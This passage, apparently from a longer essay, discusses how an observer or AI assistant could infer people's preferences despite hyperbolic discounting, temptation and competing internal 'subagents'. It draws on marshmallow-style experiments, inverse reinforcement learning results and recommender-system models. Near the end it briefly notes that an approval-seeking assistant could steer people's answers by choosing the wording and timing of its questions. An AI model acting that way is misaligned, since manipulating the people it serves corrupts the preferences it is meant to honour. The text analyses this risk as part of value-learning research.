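Evans and colleagues, whose simulated diner was an earlier example of temptation, turned these distinctions into a method of inference. They first modeled a person walking through a small town on a grid, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each place gives one amount of utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is very tempting up close. The person discounts hyperbolically and chooses by the softmax rule.

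The naive and sophisticated models differ in one term, the delay. When a naive walker imagines reaching the corner by the doughnut shop, the model still counts delay from the present, so the doughnut is several steps away during planning. For a sophisticated walker, the model resets the delay to zero at the corner. Walkers may also hold false beliefs, such as that the noodle shop is open, which they correct by Bayes' rule when they see the shop.

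The next step is to use the model to infer the unknowns from the observed walk. These are how much the person likes each place, what they believe, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of the bias. Evans and colleagues gave every combination of these unknowns a starting probability, calculated how likely each combination was to produce the walk, and used Bayes' rule to update all the probabilities together.

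In one example, a walker called Alice sets off along the shortest path to the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so if she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doughnut is worth 6 and $k = 1$ per step. The near doughnut shop is four steps from the start. The café is seven steps away, and the path to it passes within one step of the far doughnut shop when the café is still three steps off. At the start, the near doughnut is worth $6/5 = 1.2$, so she heads for the café only if its value divided by 8 is more than 1.2, meaning the café is worth more than 9.6. When she is one step from the far doughnut shop, that doughnut is worth $6/2 = 3$, so she gives in only if the café's value divided by 4 is less than 3, meaning the café is worth less than 12. Her route therefore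 shows that she values the café at between 9.6 and 12, which is more than a doughnut but not overwhelmingly more.

Another walker, Beth, goes to the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be a sophisticated discounter keeping away from temptation. If the noodle shop is closed, she may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed, then settled for the café. The model gives each explanation a probability.

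The earlier probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café was based on three walks. The diner ate at the café on only one of them, and took Beth's route to get there. A model without temptation can explain that detour only as noise, and then makes vague predictions about what the diner will do next. The probability would be higher if the observer initially assumed that very noisy choosers are rare.

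Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café rated four explanations of each new walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, 71 people without that evidence wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and their top three explanations for each walk were the same three as the model's. In the last experiment, 54 per cent of the 50 people who saw the three walks concluded that the walker preferred the café.

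That is 27 people out of 50, which is no evidence of a real majority, but it does suggest that many people don't simply count visits. The first two experiments are better evidence that the model reasons about temptation roughly as people do. None of the three can show that the model's inferences or people's are right, because the walkers were invented and had no true preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

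### What behaviour leaves open

The inference about Alice works because the model allows only a few kinds of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that restriction. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

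Their first theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. More data cannot help, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. The six-year-old who takes two sweets may prefer two soon and plan perfectly, or prefer four later but give too much weight to the present. The child may also care about nothing and grab the nearest sweets by reflex, or hate sweets and fail completely at avoiding them.

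Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, the usual way to rule out silly ones, doesn't rule out the last two. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of values and planner. "The child wants to do exactly what the child does" needs hardly more than a description of the behaviour, so it is among the simplest explanations. Flipping the sign of both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the explanation that the child wants sweets and pursues them sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that the child wants the opposite and gets everything backwards.

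They also argue that the explanation we would accept is much more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to include details of human error, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture backed by informal arguments, and all claims about simplicity depend somewhat on the choice of programming language. But the flipped explanation is a serious problem even if this conjecture is wrong, since an assistant that acted on it would do the opposite of what the child wants.

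Suppose we rule out the silly planners, and know exactly how steeply a child discounts and whether the child is naive or sophisticated. Even then, unlimited observation of behaviour in one environment generally leaves the rewards too uncertain to work out what the child would do without the bias. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* for nearly all environments in which every episode must end.

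The sweets show how this can happen. At $k = 0.2$, the prospect of waiting for four sweets is worth 1.33 to the child. Each sweet may be worth one unit, with the delay cutting the total from 4 to 1.33. Or the sweets at the end may be worth nothing, and starting to wait may give the child an immediate pleasure worth 1.33, perhaps from the adult's approval. Both explanations give the same choice probabilities. Without the discounting, the child should wait under the first explanation, because 4 is more than 2, but not under the second, because 1.33 is less than 2. An assistant trying to help the child choose as they would without the bias could not determine from the choices whether to recommend waiting.

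### Learning the bias from data

Perhaps an observer could learn from data how a person plans, instead of assuming a particular bias. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated choosers on a 14-by-14 grid, where seven squares gave rewards or penalties. Some choosers were naive or sophisticated discounters, some had short horizons, and others were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The researchers also included an unbiased chooser, and a noisy version of each. A neural network learned how each type planned, and the researchers then used it to infer rewards. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred values.

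| What the observer does | All choosers | Naive discounters | Noisy naive discounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% | 86% | 53% |
| Assumes softmax choice | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| Learns the bias from tasks where the rewards are known | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| Learns the bias, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% | 88% | 76% |
| Learns the bias with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |

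Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one, provided the observer had something to start from. Without that, the method failed almost completely, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The neural network was also less accurate than an exact planning model. For unbiased choosers, the exact model recovered 98 per cent of the available reward, while a network that had learned from known rewards recovered 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. Their objection to neural planners dates from 2019 and may well weaken as the networks improve, but observers will still need a starting assumption.

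The most successful method adapts naturally to children. We can offer a child one sticker or three with no wait, and assume the child wants three. We can then add delays and see how the choices change, which measures the child's discounting separately from their liking for stickers. This relies on the child planning in the same way across tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. One reason to doubt it is the finding that Japanese children wait better for food and American children for gifts.

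### How much help is enough

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that, given a small set of them, the rest can be learned from data.

Some useful assumptions are very modest. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of fixing the immediate reward of an outside option at zero. In the sweets case, we could assume that sitting on a chair and waiting is no fun, which rules out the explanation that the child enjoys the wait and doesn't care about the sweets. The ambiguity gets worse if a person's values may change during observation, because it can arise again at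 every step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces it by assuming that values switch only rarely. That seems reasonable for a child's tastes over a week, but much less so over ten years.

Varying the situation also helps. Shortening the wait from ten minutes to five should make waiting more attractive to a child who values the four sweets, but should make no difference to one who only likes the moment of starting to wait. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that data from environments that differ enough in where actions lead can suffice to predict behaviour in a new environment, even when the rewards remain partly uncertain.

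Changing the available options can show how well someone foresees their own choices. The economist David Freeman shows that an extra opportunity to act can make a sophisticated person, but not a naive one, act earlier, even if they never use it. In the sweet jar example, if the child cannot open the jar on Tuesday, the sophisticated child waits on Monday, because five sweets on Wednesday, valued at half, are still better than two now. If the child can also open it on Tuesday, the sophisticated child empties it on Monday. The naive child takes the five on Wednesday in both cases.

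A person's biases can help reveal their preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie close to a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids both, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one they like better. Alice's detour was useful for a similar reason, because we would learn less about how much someone likes doughnuts if they walked straight to the café and ate there.

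The most direct extra evidence is what the child says at breakfast. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a statement is more behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse planner could produce any statement from any values. So the child's statement helps only if we assume that people's rankings of distant options are a fair guide to their values. I suspect most parents would make that assumption without noticing.

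### Discounting at different ages

Children generally discount delayed rewards more steeply than adults do, and the curve tends to flatten through adolescence. The reason is less clear, because older children may care more about later rewards, but they also have a better idea of how long ten minutes is, know more about which adults keep their word, and have more ways of passing the time. An estimate of $k$ based only on choices combines the effects of all these differences.

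Suppose $k$ falls from 0.2 at age six to 0.1 at age nine. At nine, two sweets soon are worth 1.90 and four later are worth 2.00, so the child now waits, even though their liking for sweets hasn't changed. An observer still using the $k$ estimated at six would have to conclude that four sweets had become more than 2.7 times as good as two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods that model people's biases, including the one by Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. That assumption may do little harm for an adult over a few weeks. But a system that followed a child for several years would need to let $k$ change, and would then face the harder problem of telling a change in patience from a change in taste.

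### When is discounting a mistake?

The myopic-choice model treats the discount function as a bias. We could instead treat it as part of what the child values, in which case taking the two sweets is what the child wants. The behaviour is the same either way, so we need something other than the behaviour to justify the choice.

Early economists were sure that discounting was a fault. Ainslie quotes William Stanley Jevons, who thought that future pleasures ought to move us as strongly as present ones once we allow for uncertainty, but that "no human mind is constituted in this perfect way". Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk attributed discounting partly to a defect of will. Strotz, however, saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who is at odds with their later self, as long as they take the conflict into account when they plan.

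Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that inconsistency over time follows from a reasonable kind of concern for the future. They think a forward-looking person should care about their overall well-being on later days, and not only about the pleasures of each day. Suppose a child gives tomorrow's well-being a weight of $a$, the next day's $a^2$, and so on, and that well-being on each day includes the same concern for the days after it. A treat on Wednesday then counts twice on Monday, once through Wednesday's well-being and once through Tuesday's, because on Tuesday the child will be looking forward to it. The resulting weights on successive days' pleasures are $1, a, 2a^2, 4a^3$ and so on, which is the quasi-hyperbolic function with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 2a$. A child with these values would change their mind just as the child with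 the sweet jar does, and it would be odd to call the cause a defect.

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes from what they call the long-run perspective, meaning what a fully informed person would now wish for their future behaviour. They admit that this is a choice, since a person's preferences at different times conflict and any change may please one self at the expense of another. Sometimes the preferences agree on which outcome is worse. The sophisticated child who empties the jar on Monday gets two sweets, and on every day ranks that below waiting for eight on Thursday, even on Monday, when eight later counted as four. The naive child takes five sweets on Wednesday, and here the perspective matters, because on Wednesday the child prefers those five to eight on Thursday.

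The original sweets case resembles Wednesday's. At the table the child prefers two sweets, but at any time more than four minutes earlier the child prefers four. The better reason to side with the earlier ranking is that the child made it while considering both rewards from a distance, which is closer to the calm judgement that reflective endorsement requires. Siding with it is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but a mild one, because the observer holds the child to the child's own ranking.

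No such reason applies to a child who prefers the two sweets at every distance, as a steep exponential discounter does. An observer who overrules that child is relying on Jevons's view that time alone should not matter, which the child may never have held. The fact that children tend to become more patient as they grow up isn't enough to justify overruling the child either. Children also tend to lose their taste for Kool-Aid, and nobody thinks a four-year-old who enjoys it is making a mistake.

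## The competing-subagent model

In the myopic-choice model, the six-year-old has a single set of values and chooses two sweets because they are available sooner. In the competing-subagent model, the child has several parts with different aims, and the choice results from a contest or bargain between them. One part wants four sweets and doesn't mind waiting, while another wants whatever is on the table. An observer who sees the child take the two sweets has to work out which part's preference the choice reflects.

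*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) sorts economists' explanations of such choices into three families. In the first, people give too much weight to the present, as in the models of Strotz, Laibson, and O'Donoghue and Rabin. In the second, a far-sighted self and a short-sighted self compete for control. In the third, which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed, there is only one self, but each option has a degree of temptation as well as a value.

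### Planners, doers and bargains

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 version has a planner and a series of doers. The planner cares about the person's whole life. Each doer exists for one period and cares only about that period's pleasures, but the doers make the choices. Thaler and Shefrin compared the planner to the owner of a firm whose managers have their own aims. An owner can change the managers' incentives or restrict what they may do, and a planner can likewise make a doer feel guilty about indulging or adopt a rule that takes the decision away. In the sweets case, the planner is the part that says at breakfast that four sweets are better, and the doer at the table doesn't care about the doer who will exist ten minutes later.

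Janet Metcalfe and Walter Mischel proposed a psychological version in 1999, in which a hot system reacts quickly and emotionally to whatever is in front of the child, and a slower cool system keeps track of the plan and the reasons for it. The hot system works from early in life, the cool one matures during childhood, and stress shifts control towards the hot one. On this account, covering the marshmallows or thinking of them as clouds helped children wait by weakening the hot system's reaction.

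Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's dual-self model, from 2006, turns the contest into a game between a long-run self and a series of short-run selves. Both kinds of self enjoy the same things in the present, but a short-run self gives no weight to the future. The short-run self chooses, but the long-run self moves first and can change what the short-run self wants, at a cost. In the simplest case the cost is proportional to the immediate pleasure that the person turns down, and the two selves together behave like one person who maximises

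$$V(a) = U(a) - g\left[\max_b u(b) - u(a)\right]$$

Here $U(a)$ is the total enjoyment from option $a$, $u(a)$ is the immediate part of that enjoyment, and $g$ is how unpleasant it is to resist each unit of immediate pleasure.

In Ainslie's later work, the competing parts are the same person at successive moments, with no separate planner. Each is a hyperbolic discounter biased towards its own present, and they bargain with one another. The child at the table would like to take the two sweets today and have every later self wait. But a child who sees today's choice as a precedent for every later one has to compare giving in every time with waiting every time.

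Suppose the adult makes the offer five times, once every 15 minutes, and $k = 0.2$ per minute. A child who considers only the first offer takes the two, as before. Over all five offers, taking two every time is worth 2.94 and waiting every time is worth 3.04, so a child who treats the first choice as a precedent for the rest waits. Tastes and discounting are the same in both cases. But the bargain is fragile, because one lapse may convince the child that the later selves won't keep to it, which removes the reason to wait.

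### The cost of resisting

Fudenberg and Levine's version is the easiest to test against the myopic-choice model. Suppose each sweet is worth one unit and the long-run self doesn't discount over ten minutes. A child who waits turns down two sweets that are almost within reach, so waiting is worth $4 - 2g$, while taking the two sweets is worth 2. The child therefore waits if $g$ is below 1.

At $g = 0.5$ the child waits, and the wait is worth 3. If an adult had put the two sweets in a cupboard beforehand, leaving only the four, the same wait would have been worth 4. The child would therefore give up as much as one sweet to have the temptation removed, despite being able to resist it. A sophisticated myopic child who would wait anyway would give up nothing, because the cupboard doesn't change what that child gets.

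An adult offers, an hour ahead, to put the two sweets away. The table shows how many of the four later sweets each of five children would give up, at most, in return.

| Child | Choice at the table | Most the child would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic and sophisticated, $k = 0.1$ | Waits | 0 |
| Myopic and sophisticated, $k = 0.2$ | Takes two | 1.7 sweets |
| Myopic and naive, $k = 0.2$ | Takes two | 0 |
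| Self-control cost, $g = 0.5$ | Waits | 1 sweet |
| Self-control cost, $g = 1.5$ | Takes two | 2 sweets |

A child's willingness to pay to have the sweets put in the cupboard does little to distinguish the models if the child would otherwise give in. It is more informative for children who would wait anyway, because only those with a self-control cost would pay. The wait is just as long and dull with the sweets in the cupboard, so the payment also distinguishes temptation from boredom, which is hard to do in a marshmallow test.

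One complication is that a myopic child who is unsure of being able to wait may give up sweets for the cupboard as insurance against giving in. If the child expects to give in with probability $p$, and values each sweet at one unit when thinking ahead, the insurance is worth $2p$ sweets. A myopic child who gives up a whole sweet must therefore think the chance of giving in is at least one half. An observer could check this by letting the child wait successfully a few times before offering the cupboard.

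The two models also have different implications for how to help. Take the child with $g = 1.5$, who would grab the two sweets. If an adult talks this child into sitting in front of them for ten minutes, the child gets four sweets, but resisting subtracts 3 from their value, leaving 1 instead of the 2 from giving in. By the long-run self's standard, giving in was the better choice. Putting the sweets away would have given the child the full 4. An assistant that knew only that, at breakfast, a child preferred four sweets could therefore make things worse by encouraging willpower. In the myopic-choice model, resisting subtracts nothing, so it doesn't matter how the adult gets the child to wait.

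Taken literally, the formula implies that covering the sweets with a cloth has no effect, since the child can still take them. Mischel's results suggest otherwise, so a realistic version would let $g$ depend on what the child can see or is thinking about, as in the model of hot and cool systems.

### Children who pay to lock chocolate away

Some children want their options restricted. In *Patience, self-control and the demand for commitment*, Alan and Ertac (2015) asked children to plan how to spread chocolate over two days, offered them a way to commit to the plan, and later observed what they chose. They report "a large demand for commitment among children".

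*Does a Forward-Looking Perspective Affect Self-Control and the Demand for Commitment?* (Alan, Ertac and Gumus, 2020) reports a later, similar experiment with 2,270 children, aged about nine, in 21 Istanbul primary schools. Researchers told the children that in two weeks each would get four chocolates to eat over two days, and asked for a plan. Each child also had three small gifts and could give up one to have the second day's chocolates locked away. The lock might fail, in which case the child would get the gift back and could eat freely.

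Of these children, 44 per cent paid for the lock. Many had reason to, since those who ended up free to eat had planned to eat an average of 1.84 chocolates on the first day and ate 2.43. Only 3 per cent of children planned to eat all four on the first day, but 33 per cent did.

Because the lock failed at random, Alan and colleagues could see what children who had paid for it did without it. In the half of schools that had not taught a programme on thinking about the future, 52 per cent of the children who had paid for the lock ate more than they had planned, compared with 48 per cent of those who hadn't paid. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the buyers were sophisticated myopic children who could predict their own behaviour well, they should have overeaten much more often than the others. Nearly half of the buyers did not need the lock, which is what we would expect if some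 children pay to avoid the effort of resisting.

It is also what we would expect if many children were unsure what they would do, or hadn't fully understood the offer. In the schools without the programme, children who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to buy the lock, as were children who liked chocolate. Neither model seems to explain why a child who dislikes chocolate would be keener to lock it away. But very few children disliked chocolate, and that pattern mostly disappears in the full sample. The price was also low, so a child didn't need to expect much trouble to think the lock worth buying. Children who bought it still had the chocolates in front of them while they filled in a survey at the second visit, so the lock didn't spare them the sight of the chocolates.

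Older children also accept commitments that carry a penalty but no reward. Robinson, Pons and colleagues (2018), in *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, studied 1,205 American pupils, mostly aged 10 to 14, at schools that paid symbolic dollars each week for good behaviour. The researchers asked pupils whether they wanted to earn 10 per cent more than usual the following week. They then offered some of those who said yes the chance to commit to losing 20 per cent of their usual pay if they fell short, with no bonus if they succeeded. A pupil who usually earned $20 would aim for $22 and risk losing $4.

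More than a third of pupils signed up when they had to opt in, and more than half stayed in when they had to opt out. The commitment didn't change behaviour in either group. The effect of the default suggests that some of the measured demand came from reluctance to change the form, or perhaps from guesses about what the adults wanted. Robinson and colleagues also describe Mischel's earlier work on what children know about self-control. Preschoolers often choose tactics that backfire, such as imagining eating the marshmallow. By the first year of school most know that covering it helps, but they don't consistently understand why until they are about 11. A four-year-old who turns down a commitment may therefore be just as tempted as a nine-year-old who accepts one.

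These experiments are good evidence that many children expect trouble with temptation, so it would be wrong to assume that all children are naive. But they can't show which model is right. *When Commitment Fails*, a paper on commitment in saving, notes that economists explain demand for commitment with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with temptation and with dual selves. Deciding between these explanations would require running the cupboard experiment with children who were confident they could wait. Even a clear result would show only that resisting temptation is unpleasant, because one person who dislikes resisting, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, would give up as much to avoid temptation as a pair of selves would.

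### Engagement and value

Recommender systems face the observer's problem on a large scale, because they record what people watch but not which part of the person wanted to watch it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

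In the model, a person looks at one item after another. An impulsive part of the person, called system 1, reacts first. With probability $p$, the item appeals to system 1 and the person goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise a thoughtful part, system 2, decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that it still wants more. Each item also takes time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere.

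A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $v - W$. In the second, system 1 keeps the person watching for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and gives system 2 nothing. The expected length $T$ and net value $S$ of a session are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

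If $E[S]$ is negative, system 2 foresees this and the person never opens the app. Suppose a child watches short videos, with $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Videos | $p$ | $q$ | Average number watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Even harder to stop watching | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

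A platform that measures only session length records the same rise, from five videos to eight, in the second and third rows, and can't tell that the child is better off in one and worse off in the other. If it keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, sessions get longer until $p$ passes 5/6, and then the child quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

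Content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad. If $v = 2 + 0.8p$ and $q$ is still 0.8, the child does best at $p = 0.5$, where the net value is 6 instead of 5. Session length keeps rising until $p$ is about 0.9, by which point the net value has fallen to zero.

The platform in this model sincerely wants to help its users and has no financial reason to mislead them. To do better, it needs evidence besides session length. It could ask users how long they had wanted to stay, since the excess is an estimate of $p/(1-p)$. It could also add breaks, which give system 2 a chance to take over. If many people leave at a break, they were probably staying on impulse. Demand for commitment is another source of evidence. If more users choose to add breaks to their own feeds as the platform works to increase engagement, the extra engagement is probably making them worse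 off.

### Return visits and ratings

Someone who can't stop scrolling tonight may still decide tomorrow not to open the app. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use this idea to infer value from when people come back. In their model, each visit raises the rate of later visits in two ways:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right]$$

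Here $\lambda(t)$ is the rate of visits at time $t$, $\mu$ is the rate without any influence from earlier visits, and the sum runs over all earlier visits, at times $t'$. The number $\alpha_1$ measures how strongly a session appealed to impulse, and $\alpha_2$ measures how much value it gave. The crucial assumption is that the effect of impulse fades faster, so $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$.

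Agarwal and colleagues set $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1$ in most of their simulations. If time is measured in days and the two effects have equal strength, impulse has four times the effect of value immediately after a session. A day later, value has five times the effect of impulse, and after two days it has about a hundred times the effect. An observer who knows what was in each session and sees enough visits can therefore separate the two. Agarwal and colleagues prove this under some further conditions, including that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Many real recommenders would break that condition, since they learn from every visit.

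Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. It recovered the users' values well when the two effects faded at different speeds, and badly when they faded at the same speed. When the users' impulses and values diverged even slightly, recommending by engagement gave them only about half the utility that the new method did. This is good evidence that the method works if its assumptions hold. It is harder to say whether they do, because habits can also last. The model leaves out long-term addiction, and a child who opens a game every day out of habit would look like a child who values it. Children are also a difficult case because they often don't decide when to come back. A six-year-old may return to an app because a parent needed half an hour to cook.

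Anwar and colleagues compare choices with ratings instead. They assume that both depend on an item's lasting value and its temptation, but that people give value more weight when rating than when choosing. Suppose a child's choices depend 30 per cent on value and 70 per cent on temptation, and the child's ratings 80 per cent on value and 20 per cent on temptation. A cartoon with a value of 2 and a temptation of 8 scores 6.2 as a choice and 3.2 as a rating. A nature film with a value of 6 and a temptation of 2 scores 3.2 as a choice and 5.2 as a rating. The child picks the cartoon but rates the film higher, and an observer who knows the weights can work out each item's value and temptation from the two scores. The weights are partly assumed, however, and a child's rating may also reflect what the child thinks a grown-up wants to hear.

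Knowing exactly what someone values isn't enough to decide what to recommend, because they may ignore the recommendation. One of the three researchers once rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. Anwar and colleagues therefore aim to maximise the value of what people actually watch, which sometimes means suggesting something less worthy that they won't ignore. It may also mean suggesting nothing to a student who is putting off revision.

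### Why the long-term part tends to win

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. They say that they chose this perspective, and the mathematics does not require it. One possible justification is that the long-term part tends to win when people think things over.

A reader's comment on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, an essay about how preferences compete within a person, explains why this might happen. Someone gets drunk at a party and feels terrible the next morning. The part that wants to be productive now has a reason to prevent the next party, perhaps by committing not to drink. The part that wants to have fun cares only about the present, so it has no reason to protect its chances of having fun next weekend. Only the productive part tries to restrict the other, so it should eventually win.

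In the sweets case, suppose the long-term part has a one in ten chance each morning of getting a parent to lock the sweets away for good. The short-term part never plans to unlock them. After 30 days there is a 96 per cent chance that the sweets are locked away, however strong the craving is at eleven o'clock.

The commenter acknowledges that plenty of people go on partying for years, and suggests that friends and advertisements keep reviving the short-term part. People can also come to see themselves as partygoers, so that a long-term part of them favors partying too. If something such as a birthday or a visit from a generous grandparent undoes the lock on one day in ten, the sweets end up locked away only about half the time.

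Even where the prediction is right, it explains why the long-term part has power but gives us no reason to think that part has authority. If one of two sisters always plans ahead to get the front seat of the car, she will usually get it, but her planning doesn't entitle her to it. Any long-term aim has the same advantage, whatever the aim is. A boy may hold a grudge against his brother for months and, on a sudden kind impulse, want to share his sweets with him. The part of him that holds the grudge can plan for such moments, while the impulse comes too suddenly for any planning. If the grudge wins, we shouldn't conclude that the boy really wanted to be unkind.

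Which part "wins on reflection" can also depend on when the child reflects. At breakfast the sweets are hours away and the short-term part has little influence, so asking the child then largely leaves that part out of the decision. Breakfast may still be the best time to ask, but then the answer's authority depends on how well the child compared the options, and we would have to check that the child considered how much fun the two sweets would be.

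A better argument for siding with the long-run self in Fudenberg and Levine's model is that this self counts everything the short-run self cares about. It counts the pleasure of the two sweets at full value, along with the four sweets and the unpleasantness of resisting. Many long-term aims aren't impartial in this way. A seven-year-old's ambition to win a piano competition, for example, may give no weight to afternoons spent playing outside.

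More self-control doesn't always bring people closer to what they want. The programme in the Istanbul schools was eight weeks of stories and activities about imagining the future. Children who took part planned to eat slightly less chocolate on the first day than children in the other schools. They were also more likely to eat less than they had planned, with 21 per cent doing so compared with 13 per cent in the other schools. Alan and colleagues suggest that some of these children may have wanted to prove to themselves that they were patient. An assistant that always backed restraint would approve, even though these children, like those who ate more than planned, had not followed their plans.

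### Conflicts without a tempter

In some conflicts neither side is impulsive. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes Bob, who sees himself both as a vegan and as a good member of his family. The two preferences rarely conflict, since being a good relative has little to do with his daily shopping, but then his family serves him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whichever preference he acts on, Bob may feel guilty about neglecting the other and try to make up for it, perhaps by donating to an animal charity or being especially grateful to his hosts. An observer who recorded only what he ate would miss the neglected preference, but his behavior afterwards could provide some evidence of it.

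John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, gives a more formal account of such conflicts. In his example, a person won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, but would be glad to have both toppings together. No single ranking of the pizzas explains this, but it makes sense if the person is a committee that swaps only when every member agrees. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, so each can block a swap that takes its topping away.

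This differs from indifference. Suppose a child who plays the piano refuses to switch to drums, and would also refuse to switch back after starting drums. If the child were indifferent, a small bribe, such as a free pair of drumsticks, should be enough to get the child to switch. If one part of the child loves the piano, the drumsticks don't make up for losing it, and the child still refuses. An observer who sees only that the child has kept up the piano for years can't conclude that the child prefers it, because the child may just have started with it.

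Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles. Each member has an ordinary ranking of the options, and the committee accepts a change if no member objects. A finite committee is enough for finitely many options. The result also covers preferences that depend on history, such as preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia, if we treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different situations. According to his later post *Why Not Subagents?*, the idea came from asking what the world's financial markets maximise. Traders who each maximise something can form a market that nobody can exploit, even though the market as a whole maximises nothing.

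The committee doesn't explain the sweets case, because its members never give in to anything and it would keep whatever the child already had. But it shows that some internal conflicts have no long-term side for an assistant to support.

### Which part should an assistant serve?

An assistant could accept the outcome of the contest between subagents and give people whatever they end up choosing. For a child with a tempting app, this means the app's designer can decide which subagent wins.

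The assistant could ask the child instead, but the answer may depend on how and when it asks. "Would you like your sweets now?" appeals to one part of the six-year-old, and "Shall I help you get four?" appeals to another. A seven-year-old may want to quit the piano when asked during scales and want to continue when asked after a concert. All these answers can be sincere. An assistant that chooses the wording and the timing can largely control the answers it gets, and if its goal is people's approval, it has an incentive to do so.

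It might try to learn what each part wants and find a fair compromise. In the sweets case, an easy compromise is to put the two sweets out of sight and perhaps give the child something fun to do during the wait. Compromise is harder when the parts want incompatible things, because there is no obvious scale for comparing a love of the piano with a love of football. Making the parts more capable may not help. *Selection processes for subagents* (2022) discusses how such parts might arise in brains and in neural networks. The essay expresses doubt that, if all the parts became more intelligent and better at communicating, they would together reliably pursue what humans would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

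Finally, the assistant could ask people how they want their internal conflicts resolved. This respects the person more than imposing a rule does, but it may not give a unique answer. The same person may conclude that careful reasoning should decide if they start by reasoning carefully, or that feelings should if they start from strong feelings. Because each starting point can lead people to endorse it, the answer could depend on which one the assistant prompts first.

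### Are the parts real?

All these options assume that the mind has distinct parts. A sceptic can reply that a system often has many accurate descriptions. We could describe a thermostat as a truce between a part that wants warmth and a part that wants cold, and predict its behaviour accurately, but nobody would worry about being fair to both. A child's mind may contain thousands of overlapping habits, feelings and ideas, and an observer who sees two characters in it may be choosing a convenient summary. Many conflicts also don't look like bargaining. A girl who wants to tell the truth and also wants to spare her friend's feelings doesn't usually arrange to lie today in exchange for being honest tomorrow.

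Wentworth's result can't answer this objection. If a committee can represent any preferences that aren't circular, then finding one that fits someone's behaviour is no evidence that the person contains a committee. *Selection processes for subagents* also treats the existence of subagents in the brain as unsettled. A reader's comment there offers a simpler account, in which people can't think about every aspect of a complicated future event at once, so they find it attractive when they attend to one aspect and unattractive when they attend to another. On this account, "subagents" is just a vivid name for the conflicting preferences.

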